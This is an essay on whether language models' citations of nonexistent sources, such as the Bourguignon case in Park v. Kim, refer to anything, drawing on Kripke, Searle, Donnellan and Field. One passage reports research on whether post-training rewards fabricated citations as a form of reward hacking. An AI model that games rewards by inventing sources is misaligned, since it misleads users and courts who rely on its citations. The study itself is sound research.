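# What Language Models' Statements About Nonexistent Sources Refer To

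## Fabricated sources and the question of what they mean

A fabricated source is a cited work that does not exist. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes cite such works, such as a journal article nobody wrote or a judgment no court issued. The citation usually has the right form for its field, and the model may go on to describe what the work argues or decides. Engineers call this "hallucination", the usual word for fluent model output that is false or unsupported, although they disagree about the exact definition. Philosophers of language have argued for more than a century about names that refer to nothing, such as "Pegasus". Fabricated citations complicate that debate because it is unclear whether the model means anything by its words.

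### The Bourguignon case

An unusually well-documented fabricated source appears in *Park v. Kim* (2024), a ruling by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, Connecticut and Vermont. A lower court had dismissed Minhye Park's lawsuit because she kept defying orders to hand over evidence, and she appealed. In September 2023 her lawyer, Jae S. Lee, filed a reply brief that cited only two court decisions, one of which the judges could not find. The brief named it "Matter of Bourguignon v. Coordinated Behavioral Health Servs., Inc." and gave its location as "114 A.D.3d 947 (3d Dep't 2014)". A New York lawyer would read that as a 2014 decision of the Third Department, printed on page 947 of volume 114 of the third series of the Appellate Division's reports.

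On November 20, 2023, the court ordered Park to submit a copy. Nine days later Lee replied that she was "unable to furnish a copy of the decision". She had been looking for authority on a point she thought uncontroversial, that the minimum wage should be the basis for compensating an injured worker who has no income records for the previous year. Her own search found nothing, so she asked ChatGPT, which produced *Bourguignon*. She added that she had not cited any specific reasoning or decision from the case.

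The judges upheld the dismissal for reasons unrelated to the citation. They wrote that lawyers must at the very least read the authorities they rely on, and so confirm that those authorities exist. They said Lee's brief "presents a false statement of law to this Court" and referred her to the court's Grievance Panel. It is not obvious which statement they meant. They never discussed whether the minimum-wage rule is correct New York law, and it may be. They seem to have treated as false the claim that a decision called *Bourguignon* supports the rule.

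On the day of the ruling, the law professor Eugene Volokh wrote in *Second Circuit Refers Lawyer for Disciplinary Proceedings*, on The Volokh Conspiracy, that this was the thirteenth such case he had seen in a year. By November 2026, the researcher Damien Charlotin had logged 2,334 court cases involving hallucinated material, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). Charlotin's quarterly count fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 376 in the third, which he attributes largely to better models and tools. His database covers only what courts notice and write about, so it is a poor guide to how often models fabricate.

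### How a language model produces a citation

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A sampling step then draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the process repeats with the longer text.

The probabilities come from training. In the first stage, pretraining, developers adjust the model's internal numbers, its weights, over an enormous body of text so that the tokens which did come next receive higher probability. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) give the quantity that training tries to make small, in essence, as

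L = E[ −Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) ]

Here x₁, x₂ and so on are the tokens of a document, p is the probability the model assigned to each token given the tokens before it, and E is the average over the training documents. L is small when the model gave high probability to what people wrote. The formula has no term for truth, and the training text could not supply one because its statements are not labeled true or false, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out.

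This mechanism could plausibly have produced *Bourguignon*. New York sends appeals from its Workers' Compensation Board to the Third Department, whose decisions in those appeals have titles of the form "Matter of [worker] v. [employer]". A request for New York authority on an injured worker's pay therefore makes "Matter of" a likely opening and "3d Dep't" a likely ending. The surname is less predictable because thousands of names could follow "Matter of", each with a small probability, and the model samples one. Once "Bourguignon" is in the text, it becomes part of the input for every later token, and the model generates an employer, a volume and a page number in the same way. None of these steps requires the decision to exist. This account is a reconstruction from the general mechanism, since the opinion reproduces neither Lee's prompt nor ChatGPT's answer.

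*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that three chatbots, asked for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, gave three different titles, all wrong, with three wrong years. A single model, asked three times for Kalai's birthday, gave three different wrong dates. Kalai and his colleagues attribute such errors to fitting a model to the distribution of text when some facts in that text follow no pattern, and they caution against blaming word-by-word generation, since people also speak one word at a time. Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text occur there exactly once, their analysis predicts that a model that has only been pretrained will get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

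This account does not easily explain invented citations. Books and articles tend to appear more than once in the training text, so Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, saw no statistical reason for pretraining to produce invented ones. Post-training may be part of the explanation. At this stage, developers refine the model further, often by having people compare pairs of answers and then making the preferred kind more probable. They also tune models to do well on tests. Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests encourage guessing, because a right answer earns a point while "I don't know" earns the same zero as a wrong answer.

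*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) provides some direct evidence on the effect of post-training. Naboulsi put 900 questions about law, science and medicine to twelve models with downloadable weights, at different stages of training. The fabrication rate was 4.8% in models that had only been through pretraining and 56.7% in those that had also been through post-training. Asking for citations raised the rate sharply in the second group but not in the original models of the first. Naboulsi's verdict on whether the cause is reward for answers that look well sourced is "possibly, but not proven", since the models may simply be following an instruction to supply citations. Only an experiment that changed the reward during training could separate the two explanations.

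The discussion so far concerns models that answer from their weights alone, which contain no list of court decisions to check a name against. When a model has a search tool, software sends a query to a database and inserts the results into the text that the model continues, so the model can copy a real citation from them. Legal researchers can now set this up themselves. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a connector that links chat assistants to CourtListener, a free archive of American court records.

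Search makes models less dependent on their weights, but they still rely on them to some extent. When Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, asked three search-equipped models for the bibliographic details of 931 real papers, 83.6% of the individual details were right, but only 50.9% of the entries were entirely correct. Accuracy was 27.7 percentage points lower for recent papers than for famous ones, which is hard to explain if the models were simply copying what the search returned. Many such errors are corrupted citations, which cite a real work but get some details wrong, and these raise different questions from citations of a work that never existed. Training with search may also lead models to fabricate more references when they have no search tool. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) compared four pairs of older and newer models without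 internet access and found more fabricated references per response in every newer one, mainly because the newer models cite much more. It conjectures that these models learned to cite often while they had a search tool and continue to do so without one.

Fabrication is still common in 2026 among models working without search. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked the models to supply it. Depending on the model, between 10.2% and 98.4% of responses named a work that the researchers could not find in any of four indexes. For the five models released in 2026, the figure was 35.3%. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, but it gave no reference in about half its responses, and 21.3% of the rest were fabrications. The test was hard because the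 prompts required a complete reference and, in 50 of the 69 passages, the missing reference had itself been a fabrication, so there was no original to recover. Using different prompts with ten models, Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, found rates from 11.4% to 56.8%. Someone using a current assistant with search should expect fewer fabrications.

### Four questions about one sentence

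The sentence "*Bourguignon* held that H" is a good example of what a model readily produces after inventing a decision. Here H is the rule Lee wanted, that the minimum wage serves as the basis when an injured worker has no income records. Nothing in Lee's account suggests that she wrote this sentence, since she says she took no holding from the case.

People who ask whether such a sentence "means anything" may be asking any of several questions. In *Denotation Without Answerability*, which also uses *Bourguignon* as an example, the pseudonymous essayist anotherpanacea observes that the parties to this debate use "meaning" for communicative intention, successful reference and much else. At least four questions need separate answers: whether the sentence has a meaning, whether the name in it refers to anything, whether the sentence is true or false, and whether the model believes it.

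The meaning of a whole sentence, as the term is used here, is its content, or the proposition it expresses. "*Bourguignon* held that H" seems to have one, since a law clerk who read it would know what to search for. But a reader's understanding doesn't settle whether a sentence has content. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, show this with an example based on the work of the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Ants crawling through sand happen to trace a pattern that looks like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". At the same moment Luke, a logic student, texts those words. Luke has said something false about the mathematician Peano, because it was Gödel who proved it. The ants have said nothing, although a passer-by could read the pattern. The question is whether a model's output is more like Luke's message or the marks in the sand.

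Reference is the relation between an expression and the thing in the world it stands for, called its bearer. "Peano" in Luke's message has a bearer. A name without one is an empty name, as "*Bourguignon*" is when used to name a 2014 decision, and it would be just as empty if Luke had written it.

The third question concerns truth conditions, meaning how the world must be for a sentence to be true. "*Park v. Kim* upheld the dismissal" is true if and only if that decision upheld the dismissal. For the specimen, "*Bourguignon* held that H", the same pattern gives "true if and only if *Bourguignon* held that H", which uses the empty name again. If a name contributes only its bearer to a sentence, this specifies no condition. One might answer that the sentence means there was a decision of that name and it held that H, in which case it is false. The judges' phrase "false statement of law" fits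 that reading. On other theories of empty names, the sentence is neither true nor false, or does not express a proposition. None of these theories bears on H itself, which can be sound law even if no court decided *Bourguignon*.

Whether the writer believes the sentence is a separate question. If Lee had trusted ChatGPT and put the sentence in her brief, she would have believed it. A dishonest lawyer who made the case up could write the same words without believing them, yet the content of the sentence, the emptiness of the name and whether the sentence is true would be the same as in Lee's case. Suppose instead that the Third Department had decided a case called *Bourguignon*, that reports of it had gone into ChatGPT's training text, and that the worker had lost on this point. Then, if the model's words refer at all, the name would refer to that case and the sentence would be false in the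 same straightforward way as Luke's. If the worker had won, the sentence would be true, but that would not help settle whether ChatGPT believed it.

If Lederman and Mahowald (2024) are right, names can refer even when the sentence they appear in has no meaning. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* considers a very simple program that picks single words at random from texts people wrote and copies them one after another. They argue that each copied name still refers to whatever the original referred to. But if the program happens to produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", they judge that the string as a whole has no meaning, because only luck put those words together. This verdict can be disputed, but it is coherent, which it could not be if reference and sentence meaning were the same thing.

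### Words that refer and speakers who refer

The question "can a language model refer?" is also ambiguous, because it could be about the model or about the words it produces. An inscription is a particular occurrence of a word. If someone writes "Shakespeare" on a blackboard five times, there are five inscriptions of one word. Inscriptions can refer, and so can agents, as when a playwright refers to the queen without naming her. Lederman and Mahowald distinguish the two because an agent may need beliefs and desires to refer, while an inscription does not. In their example, a page from a biography comes loose and blows into a malfunctioning photocopier. The copies still refer to Shakespeare, though nobody meant to make them and the photocopier has no thoughts. They call this derivative reference, because the copies inherit their reference from text that a person wrote.

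What a person's words refer to can also differ from what the person has in mind in using them, which is called the speaker's reference. A lawyer who confuses two abortion cases may write "*Roe v. Wade*" when she means *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, but her words still refer to *Roe*. Mandelkern and Linzen restrict their argument to words and leave open whether a model itself ever refers to anything. Denying that language models have beliefs or intentions is therefore not enough to show that the names they print are meaningless.

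What would make those names refer to something is a question in metasemantics, the study of why expressions have the meaning or reference they do. That "Paris" stands for Paris is a fact of semantics, and metasemantics tries to explain it. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), a book by the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, builds on Saul Kripke's answer that a name's reference depends on the history of its use. Examining only the person who says "John is in Paris" therefore won't reveal what "Paris" refers to. A language model that has never seen Paris might still print a name for it, since the history of the word runs through the texts people wrote about the city. "*Bourguignon*" has no such history leading back to a decision, and the legal style of the rest of the citation can't provide one.

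## What each part of a citation can refer to

Parts of a citation can refer to real things even when the whole citation refers to nothing. The citation for *Bourguignon*, a decision that does not exist, names a real court and a real series of law reports. This is possible because some parts of a citation are names, some work as descriptions, and some are addresses.

An author's name refers to a person, and a journal's name refers to a journal. A title is also a name, even though it consists of descriptive words. Someone who cites *A Complete Guide to Tax Law* by title is citing that book even if it leaves out half of tax law. Neither a title nor an author's name is reliable on its own, since many works share a title and "J. Smith" fits thousands of people.

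A description, such as "the paper Smith published in 2014", picks something out by a condition it meets. The year in a citation adds such a condition. "2014" names a year, but in the citation it also limits the reference to a work published that year.

An address gives a position in a system that somebody maintains. "114 A.D.3d 947" leads to page 947 of volume 114 regardless of what the publisher printed there, just as "12 Elm Street" leads to a house regardless of who lives there. Two short decisions can begin on the same page, so the citation may not identify just one. A DOI, or digital object identifier, is closer to a name, because it is a string of characters that a publisher registers for one work and it need not describe that work. But people look up a DOI as they would an address, and one wrong digit can lead to a different paper or to nothing, so it usually does more harm than a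 misspelled surname.

The whole citation is easiest to read as one long description, "the work with this title, by these authors, in this journal, from this year, starting on this page." On a strict reading, it refers to a work only if that work meets every condition. "The moon of Venus" contains the name of a real planet but refers to nothing, because Venus has no moon. Bertrand Russell's analysis of descriptions, which concerns the truth of sentences containing such phrases, would apply to a fabricated citation in the same way.

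### The decision at the Bourguignon address

The volume and page cited in Lee's brief, 114 A.D.3d 947, belong to a real decision. In a comment on Language Log's *The non-culpability of ChatGPT in legal cases*, Izzy Grosof pointed out that it is a 2014 child-support appeal that the Second Department decided, not the Third. Counsel Stack's *Kay v. Desantis* (2014) gives the same citation for the decision. The judges upheld an order raising a father's payments.

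The employer's name may also belong to a real organization. The Mental Health Association of Westchester lists itself as a founding member of Coordinated Behavioral Health Services Inc., a nonprofit in New York's Hudson Valley. Anderson-Winchell, Kocsis and colleagues (2014) report in *Coordinated Behavioral Health Services, Inc. (CBHS)* that it was incorporated in 2012, so it existed by the date of the supposed decision. ChatGPT may have picked up the name from text about this organization, or it may have combined common words that happened to match. If a name's reference depends on the history of its use, the phrase refers to the nonprofit only in the first case.

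The Second Circuit treated the decision Lee cited as nonexistent, although a real decision, *Kay*, appears at volume 114, page 947. The judges evidently expected the case name to match as well as the address. If the address alone determined what Lee had cited, she would have cited *Kay*, and "*Bourguignon* held that H" would be a false statement about a child-support ruling.

### Errors found in practice

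*Bourguignon* combines an invented title with a working address, and other fabricated citations do the same. In *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, Ansari (2026) classified 100 citations from 53 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. The detection company GPTZero had supplied the citations. Its software scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 accepted papers for references it could not find on the web or in scholarly databases, and its staff checked the results. Ansari, working alone, gave each citation a primary type, for its most obvious fault, and a secondary type.

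| Type | What is wrong | Primary | Secondary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total fabrication | Authors, title, venue and identifier are all invented | 66 | 1 |
| Partial attribute corruption | Real and invented details are mixed | 27 | 3 |
| Identifier hijacking | A working identifier belongs to a different paper | 4 | 29 |
| Placeholder hallucination | Template text remains, such as "Firstname Lastname" | 2 | 4 |
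| Semantic hallucination | The title is plausible but no work has it | 1 | 63 |

Ansari presents it as a critical finding that every citation showed more than one kind of failure. The procedure guaranteed this result, because it gave every citation two labels.

Even citations classed as "total fabrication" can contain parts that refer to real things. Ansari defines the category as having no overlap with any real scholarly work, but one example, by "John Smith and Jane Doe", names a real journal, *IEEE Transactions on Neural Networks and Learning Systems*. Another names a real 2023 conference on speech and signal processing. A third, about annotating video, has an identifier that leads to a real paper on the preprint archive arXiv, with a different title and different authors. Many expressions in these citations refer, but no work fits the citation as a whole. In at least one example, the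 journal is invented too.

Semantic hallucinations are much the same in what they refer to. Ansari's example attributes "Progress in mechanistic interpretability: Reverse-engineering induction heads in GPT-2" to "Nanda, N.", who may be the researcher Neel Nanda. A specialist can tell from the title what such a paper would be about, but no paper has that title. A placeholder such as "Firstname Lastname" is different because it is a blank that nobody filled in, so it is more like the *x* in an equation than like the name "Pegasus".

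In a citation with a hijacked identifier, the title and authors match no existing paper, but the identifier belongs to a paper about something else. *Bourguignon* has this structure, and under Ansari's scheme it would probably count as a total fabrication with a hijacked identifier as its secondary fault.

Partial corruption is the hardest type to interpret. One citation names "MuSR: Testing the limits of chain-of-thought with multistep soft reasoning", a real paper, but omits two of its authors, adds someone who was not an author and gives the wrong conference. This is naturally described as a bad citation of the real paper. Another lists nine power-systems researchers who wrote a paper together in 2020, but gets the title, volume, issue and pages wrong. Ansari classes this as a corruption of real details, yet later says that it credits the nine with a paper they never wrote. On the first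 description it could be a bad citation of their 2020 paper, and on the second it cites a paper that does not exist, but the data are not enough to decide between them.

Rao and Callison-Burch instead started from real papers. They gave each of three models a paper's title and first author and asked for its entry in BibTeX, a standard format for bibliographies, so it was always clear which paper was meant. The models produced 2,793 entries containing 23,103 details that could be scored. Of these details, 10.1% were missing, 3.5% were partly right, 1.8% were fabricated, and 1.0% were substituted, meaning they came from another real paper. The rest were correct. The researchers used fixed rules to classify 93.6% of the details and a language model to classify the others. A human checker agreed with that model on 80.4% of a sample.

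Of the 1,372 entries with any error, 895 had only one or two wrong details. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, gave the right title, authors, year and venue for "Learning to Discover Social Circles in Ego Networks" but put it on pages 539–547 instead of 548–556. Only 14 entries took three or more details from another paper. For one of these, the researchers asked GPT-5 for a 2016 cancer study and got a different 2016 study by the same first author on the same disease, with a volume and page range that fitted the other study's journal. That entry refers to a real paper, though not the one the researchers wanted.

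The two studies can't be combined into an estimate of how often bad citations are fabricated rather than corrupted. GPTZero's search selected references that it could not find, which favors fabrications, while the BibTeX prompts supplied a real title and author. Niimi (2025) made a more open request in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, asking GPT-4.1, without search, for five recent papers on each of 20 computer science topics. Of the 100 records, 15 were correct, 68 matched a real paper but had some details wrong, and 17 matched no real paper. But Niimi relied mainly on the title to decide whether a paper existed, so a different rule could move some of the 68 into the last group.

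### When a corrupted citation still refers

The strict reading is too harsh. It implies that the entry with the nine-page slip refers to nothing, because no paper meets all the entry's conditions. Researchers who count hallucinated citations use more lenient rules. According to Rao and Callison-Burch's survey of earlier work, Chelli and colleagues (2024) called a reference hallucinated if at least two of its title, first author and year were wrong. Aljamaan and colleagues (2024) scored seven details using weights agreed by librarians and physicians.

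These rules resemble a theory of ordinary names that the philosopher John Searle proposed in *Proper Names* (1958). People associate many descriptions with "Aristotle", such as that he taught Alexander the Great and that he was born in Stagira. Searle argued that no single description is essential, because historians could discover that Aristotle never taught Alexander, but that if nobody fitted any of them, Aristotle did not exist. On this cluster theory, the name refers to whoever fits enough of the descriptions. Searle deliberately left "enough" vague because people can use a name without first agreeing on what identifies its bearer. Kripke, who rejected the theory, later stated it as a vote in which some descriptions may count for more than others and the name refers to the one thing that satisfies a weighted majority.

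The cluster theory gives a sensible result for the MuSR citation, whose distinctive title outweighs its wrong conference and faulty author list. It also explains why the nine-author citation is difficult. The nine names together may identify a paper as well as a title does, but of the other details, only the year matches that paper.

The theory leaves out what the writer meant, which often seems to matter when the writer is human. In *Reference and Definite Descriptions* (1966), Keith Donnellan distinguished two uses of a phrase such as "Smith's murderer". A detective who finds Smith's body and says "Smith's murderer is insane" uses the phrase attributively, to mean whoever murdered Smith. Someone who watches the defendant rave in court may say the same words but use the phrase referentially, to pick out that man. Donnellan held that the second speaker can say something true about the defendant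 even if he is innocent, and even if nobody murdered Smith.

If a scholar cites a paper she has read but gets the title and year wrong, the citation still refers to that paper if she is using it referentially, in Donnellan's sense. Lee could not have been using her citation this way, because she had no particular decision in mind and wanted whatever decision supported her rule.

Kripke objected to Donnellan's conclusion in *Speaker's Reference and Semantic Reference* (1977). In his example, two people see Smith raking leaves in the distance and mistake him for Jones. One asks what Jones is doing, and the other answers, "Raking the leaves." By the conventions of the language, the name "Jones" still stands for Jones, so Jones is its semantic referent. Kripke defines the speaker's referent as the thing the speaker wants to talk about and believes the words stand for, which here is Smith.

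He then argued that Donnellan's cases do not show that descriptions have two meanings. People in a community that explicitly agreed to use descriptions only for things that fit them would still make mistakes about who fits, and would still use "her husband" to talk about a man who is really her lover. Since these cases would arise even there, finding them in English cannot prove that English descriptions work differently.

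If Kripke is right, what the scholar refers to can differ from what her faulty citation refers to. She refers to the paper she read. Her citation may refer to that paper, to another one, or to nothing, depending on how much error the conventions of citing allow. An editor who asks "Which paper did you mean?" is asking what she referred to. The editor can use her answer to correct the citation, but it doesn't show that the uncorrected citation already referred to that paper.

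### What could replace having a paper in mind

Kripke's definition requires a speaker with wishes and beliefs. If a language model has neither, or if nobody knows whether it has them, something else must determine which paper is intended, if anything can.

The request may determine which paper a citation is meant to refer to. In the BibTeX study, the prompt identified one paper, so there was a target even if the model wasn't referring to any particular paper. It is harder to identify a target in requests such as Niimi's, which asked for papers on a topic and left the choice to the model. Even when the request identifies a paper, the answer may refer to a different one. If someone asks for the opening line of *Hamlet* and receives the opening line of *Macbeth*, the line still comes from *Macbeth*. Similarly, GPT-5's entry for the wrong cancer study is a wrong answer to the request, but it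 is still about the study it describes.

The person who uses the output may have a paper in mind even when the model does not. A scientist who has read the MuSR paper might ask a model to format the reference and paste in the result without checking it. The scientist then refers to the MuSR paper in Kripke's sense, whatever errors the model made in the formatting. For published papers, the user's intention is the best substitute, because somebody has put the citation forward to support a claim. But this works only if the author had a particular paper in mind, and Ansari could not determine from the citations in the 53 papers what their authors intended.

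A third possibility is the text from which the model got the details. One could test this by asking whether the output would have changed if every record of a given paper had been absent from the training text. This test can be applied without a speaker, but it will often identify several works. Niimi describes an invented marketing article whose authors' names, title and journal appear to come from different publications. Influence is also a much weaker relation than reference. Thousands of articles may have helped make a journal's name probable, but a citation containing that name does not cite them all.

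A citation has a more definite source when the model uses search, because the model writes it after retrieving particular pages. But Rao and Callison-Burch could not tell whether a model had copied a detail from a page or reconstructed it from its weights, because the companies' interfaces do not show this. When nobody has adopted the output and the request named no particular paper, the citation's details are often the only evidence of what it refers to.

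### A citation split between two papers

Suppose a model prints a citation with the title and authors of paper A but the journal, year, page numbers and DOI of paper B. Both papers are real, and each detail fits only one of them. A cluster theorist can give each field *i* a weight wᵢ and compute a score for each paper:

S(A) = Σᵢ wᵢ mᵢ(A)

Here mᵢ(A) is 1 if field *i* matches paper A and 0 otherwise, and S(B) is defined in the same way. The weights in this constructed example always add up to 12, so a paper needs more than 6 points for a majority.

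| Field | Matches | Equal weights | More weight on title and authors | Balanced weights | More weight on DOI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | A | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Authors | A | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Journal | B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Year | B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Volume and pages | B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| DOI | B | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **Score for A** | | **4** | **7** | **6** | **5** |
| **Score for B** | | **8** | **5** | **6** | **7** |

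Every column scores the same citation with different weights. With equal weights, B leads A by 8 points to 4. With more weight on the title and authors, A leads by 7 to 5. Moving one point from the authors to the DOI then makes a tie, and moving another from the title to the DOI gives B the majority.

Giving every field equal weight treats the fields as independent, and they are not. In the BibTeX study, the DOI was also wrong 98% of the time when the venue was wrong, and 91% of the time when the year was wrong. If the model switched to paper B's record at the journal name and continued from there, B's four matches come from a single error, and counting them separately exaggerates the case for B. It also seems right to give more weight to details that few works share, such as a long title that may fit only one paper, than to a year that fits millions.

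The weights for DOIs need care because a DOI may belong to only one version of a work. In the BibTeX study, the judging model often treated a preprint's DOI as belonging to a different paper from the published article. The human checker treated the two as versions of the same work, and this difference explains 29 of their 102 disagreements. If A and B were a preprint and its published version, they would be the same work, and no vote would be needed to choose between them.

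*Bourguignon* shows why a majority is needed. If we give 3 points each to the case name, department, year and reporter address in its citation, *Kay* scores 6 out of 12, because it matches the year and the address. If the highest score were enough, *Kay* would probably win, since no known decision fits better. Even with the majority rule, moving one point from the case name to the address would give *Kay* 7 points and make *Bourguignon* a citation of *Kay*. Giving case names more weight avoids this and fits how the judges read the brief. But then it is fair to ask whether the weights explain what the citation refers to or only record a judgment people had already made by other means.

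Citation indexes, the databases that count how often each work is cited, face the same choice in practice. Tay (2025), in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, explains that their software must match references to the works on record even when the references contain typing errors, abbreviations or missing details. A strict rule misses some genuine citations, perhaps because one initial is wrong, while a loose rule can link a fabricated reference to a real paper with a similar title, which then receives a citation that nobody gave it. Tay calls such links incorrect, a natural description that assumes the software's match does not determine which work a reference cites.

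Hartry Field's *Theory Change and the Indeterminacy of Reference* (1973) offers a way to handle the tie in the table without breaking it. Field discussed Newton's word "mass". Relativity theory distinguishes an object's rest mass from its relativistic mass, which increases with speed, and some of what Newton said about mass fits one while some fits the other. Field argued that there is no fact about which of the two Newton's word stood for, and that it partially denoted both. On this view, a sentence containing such a word is true if it is true on both interpretations, false if it is false on both, and otherwise neither true nor false.

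When a citation fits papers A and B equally well, it partially denotes each of them. If both papers are about injured workers, "the cited paper is about injured workers" is true. If only A defends a minimum-wage rule, "the cited paper defends a minimum-wage rule" is neither true nor false. This seems a fair description of such a citation, and the theorist doesn't have to invent a reason to prefer one paper. It doesn't apply to the article by "John Smith and Jane Doe", because no paper fits that citation well enough to be even a partial referent.

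## Whether names in model output refer to real things

Calling *Bourguignon* a failure of reference assumes that other names in ChatGPT's output do refer. If no name that a language model prints refers to anything, then "*Park v. Kim*" in a chatbot's answer fails to refer just as "*Bourguignon*" does, and reference can't distinguish real sources from fabricated ones. Many philosophers who think that models' names do refer start from the causal theory of reference, which Saul Kripke developed for human speakers in *Naming and Necessity* (1980).

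### The causal theory of reference

Kripke rejected the cluster theory and other description-based accounts because people can refer to things they know almost nothing about. Koch (2025), in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, gives an example like Kripke's. Martha, who lives with an isolated community in the South Pacific, first hears of Barack Obama from a conspiracy theorist, who tells her that he was not born in the United States. When she repeats this, she says something false about Obama, even though her only description of him fits billions of other people and not him.

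Kripke explained what a name refers to by the name's history rather than by descriptions. A name is first tied to its bearer in a baptism, as when parents name their baby or the police decide that "Jack the Ripper" will stand for whoever committed certain murders. The name then passes from speaker to speaker. In Kripke's example, someone has heard of Richard Feynman, knows only that he is a famous physicist, and would have trouble telling him from Murray Gell-Mann. That person still refers to Feynman, even after forgetting who mentioned him, because the causal chain of uses leads back to Feynman.

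At each link in the chain, the person who picks up a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person who supplied it. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark lacks this intention and starts a new chain. On this account, a use of the name N refers to an object O if and only if a chain of uses connects it to a baptism of O as N, and everyone along the chain intended to preserve the name's reference when they acquired it. Kripke considered this more a picture than a finished theory. He did not spell out what the intention amounts to, which matters a great deal for a language model because it may have no intentions at all.

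### Mandelkern and Linzen's argument from history

The usual argument against reference in model output is that a model trained only on text has never seen or tasted an apple. It receives only strings of symbols, and no arrangement of symbols determines what the symbols stand for. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the strings have histories. For example, people wrote the sentences about Peano in the training text, and their uses of the name trace back to him whether or not the model can detect this.

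Their example of Luke, a student, is meant to show that the history of a name's use can be enough for it to refer. Luke texts that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete. In the full version of the example, he has read only one sentence about Peano, which was false, and he could not tell Peano from Gödel. If his message is still about Peano, then a lack of knowledge or experience cannot be what stops a model from referring to Peano when it learns from the same sentence and prints it.

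Hilary Putnam had made a similar point about words for substances. He imagined a Twin Earth where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but is a different compound, XYZ. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on both planets would have had the same beliefs about what they called "water". Yet the word referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth, because those were the liquids people had used it for. The view that reference depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head is called externalism.

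Mandelkern and Linzen do not claim to have proved that models' words refer. The chain linking a name to its bearer has to be of the right kind, and they think this depends on whether the model belongs to the community that uses the name. They deny that a speaker must think explicitly about that community, since small children refer without doing so. They find it more reasonable to require an implicit intention to use the name as everyone else does, but leave open whether models meet this requirement.

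Their last example is Izzy, who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a screen of text that responds to his brainwaves. He learns to write messages, including "Get me out of here!" Most people would accept that he refers to Peano when he writes "Peano". The example is convincing evidence that reference doesn't require sensory contact with the world. It does less to answer doubts about whether language models have intentions, because Izzy obviously has them.

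### Objections to relying on history

Ostertag (2025) argues in *Language Models and Externalism* that a word's history does not explain its reference. The argument uses a theory on which every "why" question has the form "why this rather than that?", and a good answer names something present in one case and absent in the other. For example, paresis develops only in people with untreated syphilis, and only in about a tenth of them. John's untreated syphilis explains why he developed paresis rather than José, who had no syphilis, but not why he developed it rather than another untreated patient who stayed well.

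History explains in the same way why "water" refers to H₂O rather than XYZ, since only H₂O was around when people on Earth used the word. But it does not explain why "water" refers to H₂O rather than oxygen, because oxygen was there every time too. Ostertag considers adding that ordinary speakers defer to chemists, who apply the word only to pure samples. But chemists also use the word for drinking water, which isn't pure, and what counts as water in the laboratory varies with the experiment. To say which of the chemists' uses determine what the word refers to, an externalist would have to appeal to the beliefs and abilities that history was supposed to replace.

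This argument seems to bear more on baptism, in which a thing is first given its name, than on transmission, in which the name passes from one speaker to another. A similar puzzle arises when parents name a baby, since something must make the name refer to the baby and not to the baby's nose, which is also present. But people settled what "water" and "Peano" refer to long before anyone trained a language model, and Luke did not have to settle it again. A defender of Mandelkern and Linzen can therefore admit that history alone does not explain how a word first got its reference, and still hold that a model inherits that reference.

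Ostertag's point about transmission is harder to answer. Kripke required an intention at every link in the chain that passes a name from one user to the next, so a causal connection between training text and output is not enough to make a link. Ostertag accepts that models' names could refer if models can have such intentions, or if reference does not require deferring to earlier users, but doubts that either condition holds. *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* goes further and argues that the output has no meaning at all because the intentions are missing.

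Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, reject externalism for both people and models. As internalists, they explain meaning by what happens in the minds of language users. On their view, people refer by using words with a communicative intention, and the words themselves do not refer. If a message from a person named Luke and a trail of ants spell the same sentence, a reader gets the same visual data from both but suspects only Luke of meaning something.

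They also imagine a model trained on photographs of ant trails that happened to spell English sentences, and they think it would obviously have no philosophical interest, however fluent it became. But an externalist can agree, because no chain leads from those trails to Peano. The example may even favor externalism, which explains why it would make a difference if the same strings came from Wikipedia.

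Two of their other objections matter less for citations. The first is that the causal theory suits names and words like "water" but not "here", "us" or "democracy". That is fair, but a citation consists largely of names. The second is that models process fragments with no history of their own. For example, a tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, splits "motionlessness" into "motion" and "lessness". Lederman and Mahowald have a good reply to this kind of worry. A program that works letter by letter can still produce words that refer, if it reliably reproduces the words in its training text.

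Baggio and Murphy recognize that denying reference creates a problem. If "Peano" in a machine-written biography refers to nobody, readers cannot say that the biography is wrong about Peano's life. Baggio and Murphy suggest that the text can be *about* whatever it would be about if a person had written it, even though neither the model nor its words refer. Readers could then check the biography against the facts. But something has to make the text about Peano rather than Gödel, and it is hard to see what could do that without connecting the name to Peano, which is most of what externalists mean by reference.

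### Koch and Green on what replaces the intention

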